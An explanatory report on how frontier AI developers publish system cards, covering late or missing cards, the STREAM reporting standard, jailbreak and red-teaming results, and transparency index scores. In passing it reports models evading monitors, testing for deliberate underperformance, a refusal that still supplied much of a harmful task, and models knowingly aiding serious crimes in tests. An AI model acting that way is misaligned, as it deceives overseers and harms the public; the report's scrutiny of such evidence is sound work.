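The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had the widest international membership among developers. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the AI policy archive AGORA, the companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promise to be open about how they assess and manage risks, except where the information is dangerous or commercially sensitive, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in the assessment.

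None of the pledges gave a date, so a company could publish a card three weeks late and argue, with some justification, that it had broken no promise. People came to expect a card on launch day largely because companies were already publishing them then. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* quoted the White House pledge but also compared Google with its rivals: "Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI, and even Meta", Google had published nothing.

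### Late and missing cards

| Model | Public release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | No card of its own; Gemini 3.1 Pro's card followed | About a week |

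OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, without a card. Five days later, with the card still unpublished, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), issued for a summit in Paris, said the company "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" from earlier summits. Nolan and Kahn later cited the delay as a sign that companies were becoming lax. The delay drew much less attention than Google's the following month.

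Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A day later, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental". In Nolan and Kahn's article of 9 April, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called such failures to report particularly disappointing from companies that had volunteered to do so.

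The card came out a week later. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that the company called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Bankston called the document "meager" and thought the missing red-teaming results meant that Google had either released the model before it finished testing or was now withholding results until a model left preview.

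A longer report appeared in late June, but the complaint continued. In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute.

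OpenAI said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models with a safety report two days after GPT-4.1. The argument is reasonable under the White House pledge, which applied only to models above the frontier. But Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted that GPT-4.1 beat both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks, and OpenAI had published a full system card for GPT-4.5 that February. Kahn and Nolan raised the more practical objection that, without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were below the level that would rule out release. OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's risks to be below that level, but it was now selling GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o.

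OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only through its API, the service developers use to build on its models. The limited release might have been a reason to treat the model as minor. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that the company later added it to ChatGPT.

Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of xAI's competitors, were among those who publicly criticised the company for launching Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. xAI published the card the following month.

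By 2026 the argument had moved on to model updates. On 12 February Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published any. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released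 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's tests. The timing fits, but Google had not confirmed it.

### What counts as a new release

OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 depends on which models people compare it with. It was second-tier among the models OpenAI had built by that week, but an advance on what most ChatGPT users had been using. The Seoul text is similarly ambiguous. It defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and a model can meet that standard in coding but not in mathematics.

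For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the question was when a model counts as released. Google treated a full report as due at general availability, but the White House signatories had promised reports on "public releases", which ordinarily includes a free preview open to anyone. Google was also promoting the model to American college students at the time. A preview can expose as many people to a model's risks as a finished product can, so the lawmakers' definition, based on public access, is better if a card is meant to warn users.

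Whether an old card covers a new product depends on what counts as a new model. Developers can change what a model can do by changing its weights, giving it more time to reason, adding tools or fine-tuning it for a particular job. Bankston worried that a report "once per model family" would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model. The jump in Deep Think's score suggests that adding a new mode can matter more than releasing a new version.

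xAI tried another argument in August 2025, this time about its safety framework. It had just promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answered that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

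The companies have some reason not to publish a full card for every change, because they update their products constantly and readers couldn't keep up with 200 pages each time. But they can deal with this openly, as OpenAI did with its addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card and Anthropic did by citing the Fable 5 assessment in its Opus 5 card. Readers could then judge whether the earlier work still applied. With Deep Think, Google gave its reasoning only when the Midas Project asked.

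### Developers under less pressure

The companies that Gallagher and the Fortune reporters criticised were all American, but Chinese developers had made some of the same promises. Zhipu.ai was among the first signatories at Seoul, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that MiniMax and 01.ai joined the following February, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. The Seoul signatories had also promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, and none of the three Chinese signatories is among them. IBM, Mistral and Samsung, which had also signed, are not on the list either.

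Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish documentation with their models. Neither made the White House or Seoul pledges, so critics could not accuse either company of breaking them. The definitions of "frontier" also allow a developer slightly behind the leaders to say the pledges do not cover its models.

The difference doesn't seem to come from open weights, even though anyone can download and test an open-weight model. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights and a model card, and safety researchers still criticised the card as too short. Critics seem to have put most pressure on large American companies that had signed pledges and whose closest rivals were publishing more, so the pressure is weakest on developers that never joined in, however capable their models are.

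### What the complaints achieved

Google's model card appeared a week after Fortune's article, and the criticism may have brought it forward. But Google had said on 2 April that a card was coming, so it would probably have published some document anyway. The June report is weaker evidence that criticism had an effect, since Google had announced it in April and the lawmakers wrote their letter two months after it appeared.

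The clearest gain from outside pressure was a small one. After the lawmakers' letter, Google said that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a point on which it had not answered direct questions in April. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. When questioned about Deep Think, Google gave a second explanation but published no evaluation of the update, and the card that followed came with a new product. xAI published Grok 4's card after public criticism, but it was also finishing its overdue safety framework that month and may have planned to publish the two together.

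OpenAI's and Google's replies are better evidence of a norm than the cards are. The companies argued that a particular model fell outside the rule, or that the document was on its way, when they could have said that the pledges were voluntary and that they had no obligation to publish anything. Companies tend to argue this way when they expect to be held to a rule again.

The rule is much firmer about whether a card exists than about what is in it. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. All 16 reported their main model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces, and 15 named inappropriate uses. Only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The scores measured only whether the companies had published such information, so even those five may have published rather little.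 (The broader transparency index, which covers training data and much else, uses separate scores.)

People objected to thin cards. Bankston's "meager" was a complaint about content, as was much of the lawmakers' letter. But a company that has published six pages can say it has reported, and the pledges set no minimum standard that critics could cite in reply. The UK paper had come closest to setting one, but no company had promised to follow it.

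A more detailed card can also cause its publisher more trouble than a missing one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it published a safety report that rated the model High for cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. According to Gallagher, it acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the stricter safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic of the companies' self-assessment, found the wording unambiguous. They could dispute OpenAI's reading because it had published the page, whereas critics of the GPT-4.1 release could complain only that there was no such report.

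Companies may also feel this pressure before they write the card. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Judgments about capabilities are among the most important things in a system card, and outsiders who complain that a card is late cannot know how hard the judgments were to make.

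## What benchmark results and red-teaming summaries let a reader check

To check a developer's conclusion that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, a reader has to follow the steps that led to it. The developer starts from a threat and chooses a relevant test. It then tries to bring out the model's full ability with suitable prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, which is called elicitation. The developer needs something to compare the model's score with, ideally a human baseline (the score of people on the same test). It also needs a threshold, which is a result that would indicate danger, and an argument that leads from the result to a release decision. If the card leaves out a step, the reader has to take the developer's word for that step.

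*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates good reporting with invented examples. In one, the threat is a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The group would struggle with laboratory technique, so the developer tests whether the model can troubleshoot virology experiments. In another, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting. The developer states in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to more tests.

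Published cards seldom explain clearly how their test results support their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of such documents, objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it.

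Many of the scores have also become less informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined how eight developers test for biological risk. The most common tests in recent model cards were publicly described benchmarks, and models had quickly reached the top of the useful range on all of them. A reader can't tell from a top score on such a test how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

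Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its Claude Mythos Preview card. This may be more honest when the tests no longer give a clear answer. In its June card, Anthropic called its judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. But readers can't check a score against an overall assessment the way they can against a published cut-off.

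The model tested may also differ from the one on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could affect the risk. That is a reasonable way to save work, but the reader has to rely on OpenAI to judge where the difference matters.

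### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 as a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They had consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and the capability tested, the results that would rule danger in or out, a sample question and answer |
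| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, how the developer checked their quality, who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, the elicitation methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
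| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, time allowed for interpretation, disagreements |

A report earns half a point on a criterion for meeting a stated minimum and a full point for adding most of the further details. For the sample question criterion, the minimum is one question with an answer. For the full point, the developer must also say whether the question is typical of the test.

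The 2019 template left the amount of detail to the developer, so a company could comply while disclosing very little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by making their criteria specific. For example, they asked about the question-writers' experience in the field rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. They also count only what is in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that the benchmark's creators published elsewhere unless the report repeats it. This puts companies that spread their material over several documents, as Google does, at a disadvantage, but it saves readers from having to search for the information.

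STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model, as long as readers had enough information to notice. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure whether people do better at a task with a model's help. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its Mythos Preview card, so a perfect STREAM score would cover only part of the biological evidence in that card.

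### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard, which all three researchers helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose some of the most detailed reports of the time. The companies had published them before STREAM existed, so they weren't trying to meet it.

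For most tests, two of the researchers separately rated each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short.

Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met in at least one. (Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which probably explains the smaller total.) The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and a report usually met far fewer criteria for any one test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

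None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discussed three of them:

- A sample question. Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to plan and reason.
- A full account of elicitation. Scores can change with the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power, so a low score might mean only that the developer had not tried hard enough.
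- The results that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how the results would combine to indicate a higher risk. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" that it used internally.

The remaining four are in the chart and the spreadsheet of ratings that Reed and colleagues published with the paper. The three they discussed are enough to stop a reader from following the reasoning from a threat to a release decision in any of these reports. Reed and colleagues thought a developer could publish in advance the kind of evidence that would raise its estimate of the risk, and still change its mind later. They did not want companies to bind themselves to rigid cut-offs.

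Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledged that others might rate some criteria differently. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### How an answer format hid a gain

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, created the Virology Capabilities Test to check whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 did no better than its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer.

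| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, reported by OpenAI | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers, tested by SecureBio | 35% | 44% |

On the harder version, o3 scored nine points higher than o1, an improvement of about a quarter. The format can make this much difference because in the easier version a model needs to recognise only one right answer and has a better chance of guessing it. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five if only one option is correct, but one time in 31 if one or more could be. Reed and colleagues suggested that both models had reached the limit of what the easier version could measure.

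A reader who had only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. This is not evidence that OpenAI hid the gain on purpose, because it stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out. The two versions also had slightly different questions, which may account for some of the difference. OpenAI was clearer about another benchmark, ProtocolQA, telling readers that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

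Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved, but it gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but, unlike Google, did not include confidence intervals for their virology results.

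In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the virology test's 322 questions. The model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Without that human baseline, a reader might think the score was mediocre.

How refusals are scored can also change a ranking. On SecureBio's test of molecular biology, GPT-5.5 scored 56% and refused nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions but did better on those it answered. It therefore ranks below GPT-5.5 if refusals count as wrong answers and above it if they are left out. The second ranking is more relevant to someone worried about what the model could do after a jailbreak.

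### An outside check on a 2026 card

Outsiders have examined parts of newer cards, though with less systematic methods than STREAM's. *Review of the CB risk determination*, published on LessWrong, examined Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was thin. The evidence was mostly the opinions of people who had worked with the model, possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed its help with chemical weapons.

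The reviewers also questioned whether an automated test on designing RNA sequences drew out the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model more computing power or show how its score changed as computing power increased.

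Anthropic had at least published these limits, so the reviewers could calculate how much they mattered. It also disclosed whether each test used the version with looser safeguards, and said that results came from the final version of the model unless otherwise noted. STREAM requires details like these. They give outsiders a shared set of facts for debating whether the model could have done better, though they don't settle the question.

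Comparisons are a weak point outside biology too. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf criticised Anthropic's claims about the security abilities of a model it had withheld from the public. She wanted to know how the model compared with existing automated security tools and how often it reported flaws that didn't exist. Finding thousands of real flaws is less impressive if ordinary software finds most of them, or if engineers have to sort through many false alarms.

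### What red-teaming hours can show

Red-teaming results are harder to interpret than benchmark scores. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but red-teamers choose their own attacks, so the outcome depends on their skill, time and access to the model as well as on the safeguards. If a summary reports only the number of testers and hours, readers can't tell how often attacks succeeded or which safeguards failed.

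Puresource News reported that participants in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of blocked request. This is useful evidence that such a jailbreak is not easy to find. But if testers would find one at a constant average rate, the usual 95% confidence limit after 1,000 hours without success still allows a rate of one in about every 330 hours, and people outside the company can spend far longer than that trying. Readers also can't learn anything from the total about narrower jailbreaks or the testers' skill.

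The wording of a negative result matters. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Readers need the company's severity scale to know what this result excludes, and they can't tell from the result how many less serious jailbreaks the testers found.

A model's safeguards can be weaker than those of other models even after intensive testing. OpenAI described its safeguard testing for the GPT-5.6 models as more intensive than for any earlier release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a check SecureBio ran after the model's limited release, in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 99% of the safe prompts. SecureBio decides which prompts count as high-risk, and OpenAI may reasonably classify them differently, but readers can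 compare these percentages with those of other models, which they can't do with OpenAI's statement about intensity.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has more of what a reader needs. OpenAI tested the model against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and gave refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise the attacks. In a separate test, the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers over several turns. OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt, and charted the results by number of attempts.

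A single refusal rate makes a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, Astra would withstand ten attempts only about 41% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success.

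The comparison with the older model may also be too favourable to the newer one. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had designed its fixed prompts to break earlier GPT models, and so expected those models to do worse. If the cyber figures come from the same prompts, part of the jump from 59% to 91.5% reflects how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI also ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards in the finished product, so the results probably understate how well the product resists attack, by an amount readers can't work out.

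A refusal can still include unsafe help. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a set of tasks on designing proteins with possible harmful uses, and the model stated a refusal in every run of one task. It then often suggested a supposedly safer alternative that contained much of what the task required, and scored points for it. In a table of refusal rates, all of these runs would have counted as successes for the safeguards.

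### Outside evaluators and what they publish

Developers decide how much of an outside evaluator's work goes into a card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that external evaluations take up two of the Claude 4 card's 122 pages. More recent cards give outside evaluations more space. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has separate sections for cybersecurity findings from Irregular, a security company, and from US and British government institutes, and another for Apollo Research's tests of whether the model deliberately underperforms.

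SecureBio published its own account of its GPT-5.5 evaluation, which lets readers see the limits of the work. The evaluators had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Three experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with two pre-release versions. They found that the models usually refused practical help with dangerous work, but rewording a request could weaken the refusals. SecureBio said it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan sophisticated work "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". A reader told only about the 22 hours of expert testing might have taken it as evidence that the safeguards worked.

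For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also published a summary and put the full report on its website. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio tested both the launch version and a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. The version without refusal training reliably found a known way to get genetic sequences past a commercial screening system, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task. By comparing the two results, readers can separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

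Outside testing often ends before the developer has finished changing the product. *GPT-5.5 is not just better model* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's card, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests in the version it tested. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and reported that the final version blocked the serious jailbreaks outsiders had found. But it also disclosed that the institute could not verify the final configuration, so readers have only OpenAI's word that the updated safeguards worked.

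METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It says Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers still can't see that evidence, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it and which conclusions it influenced.

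The LessWrong reviewers wanted the same for biology. Anthropic had given outside evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, including autonomy, but had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. The reviewers pointed out that SecureBio had already assessed a recent Anthropic risk report, and they thought outsiders should do similar work for every major release. An outside check would probably have helped most here, because Anthropic was uncertain about the threshold and relied heavily on expert opinion.

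### Is the reporting selective?

McCaslin and colleagues described several ways a developer could make its results look better. For example, it could publish scores only for a model with safeguards switched on, which would hide what the model could do after a jailbreak. In ordinary capability benchmarks, companies have tested many variants of a model to get a good score, or compared their own models with outdated results from competitors. McCaslin and colleagues warned that something similar might happen in safety testing, but did not claim that it had.

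Current cards contain many unflattering results. OpenAI reported near the front of the Astra card that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other "heinous crimes" in some computer-use tests (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). The evidence supports the criticism that the companies leave out details a reader needs to judge both good and bad results, but not the broader charge that they hide bad news.

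Companies have some good reasons to withhold test questions and methods. A sample question about weaponising a virus or a precise account of how testers got past the safeguards could help an attacker. Published benchmark questions can also leak into training data, and later models may then score well because they were trained on the answers. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, like the details of training data and computing power that companies also withhold.

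STREAM allows for most of this. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen and still show how hard a question is, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. Publishing one question is also much less likely to distort later results than publishing a whole benchmark. The EU code of practice requires sample outputs, but in reports to regulators. If details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM does not penalise a developer for omitting them, provided the developer gives them to an independent body and includes that body's statement in the card. None of these reasons explains why a company would leave out the number of questions, the answer format or a published human baseline. Reed and colleagues thought companies could easily fix many such gaps by copying a few facts from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

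Developers also share more with government institutes than with the public. This helps, because the institutes can test models before release and see material that would be dangerous to publish. But Reed and colleagues argued that evaluation methods are still immature and testers often work under severe time pressure, so a wider group of reviewers would catch more mistakes. The public benefits from an institute's access only if the institute can report what it found and which version it tested.

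Developers sometimes leave something out because they have overlooked it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had revised its February risk rating from very low to low. The company had not considered the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers, and its biological filters were not running there. Even a full description of the safeguards on Anthropic's public products would not have revealed this gap.

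### The pressure to find that a model falls short

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy had created pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had declared that a model reached the next thresholds for weapons or automated AI research, the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly while doing little for the public, because competitors would carry on. He felt similar pressure to conclude that the company's safeguards were on track.

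The pressure matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and Karnofsky thought it would often be. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In such cases, two honest teams could read the same results differently, and a company has a reason to prefer the more convenient reading. That makes the missing account of what would have changed the conclusion a serious problem, because a developer that commits to one before testing has less room to adjust its standard afterwards.

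Karnofsky was defending a policy change he had promoted for about a year, so the account also helped his argument. But he was admitting a weakness at his own company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also noted that the same incentive could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

Karnofsky's solution was a new policy under which Anthropic publishes regular risk reports without an implied promise to pause if the findings are bad. He expected this to make it easier to be honest. One critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong thought the new policy was even less safe, and another pointed to the money that senior people at Anthropic stood to make. That financial interest remains whatever the policy requires, because a finding of high risk can still delay a release or drive away customers.

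Anthropic has since raised two of its published risk ratings from very low to low, one for the contractor platforms and one for the chance that a model itself causes a catastrophe. This fits Karnofsky's prediction, but neither change stopped the company from releasing a model, so it has not yet had to report a finding that would do it much harm.

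## What developers disclose and omit, by count

The reviews of chemical and biological testing examined a few reports in detail. Other researchers list things a developer could disclose and count how many each one discloses. This covers many more companies and models, but a count can't distinguish a thorough disclosure from one that barely qualifies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published the best-known count, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes.) A company's score is the number of the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators that it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, the latest, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities,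 risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage policies, monitoring and who uses the model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to the record, which raised the average by almost ten points.

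Some points are much harder to earn than others. A company gets the point for reproducible capability tests only if it publishes its code and prompts. But a company that trains on a rented cloud can earn the energy point without giving a figure, if it says it doesn't have one and names the provider that does.

### Why the 2025 fall is hard to interpret

The index's average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41. Almost everything else about the index also changed over the same period.

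| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to write their own reports. They could get credit for information they had never published, and they added such information for an average of 16.6 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

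The seven companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that decline to take part may well be more secretive in general, but outsiders also miss some of what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on the six companies. It found material that the human team had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found material that the agent had missed for an average of eight. The 2025 scores draw on both searches, whereas in 2023 the team relied on its own search and the companies' rebuttals.

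The choice of companies mattered even more. Four were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged less than 22 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points instead of 17. Stricter indicators probably explain part of that smaller drop. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

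The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent to the two least transparent by 2025. The scores are stronger evidence of growing secrecy at some companies than across the whole industry.

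### Disclosures that companies withdrew

Individual answers provide firmer evidence, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed a year earlier. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens and gave figures for training compute, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta first reported using 16,000 chips, then reported the type of chip and the total hours but not how many chips it used.

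Two of the losses involve documents released with a model. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. The o3 card has much less on enforcement, and mentions that the model can refuse to call the image generator. In its Llama 2 technical report, Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it had tried to restrict, but it published neither a technical report nor such a list for Llama 4.

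Some of the changes have less to do with secrecy than with what a company offers. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship was now Medium 3, a closed model, a switch the company did not hide.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

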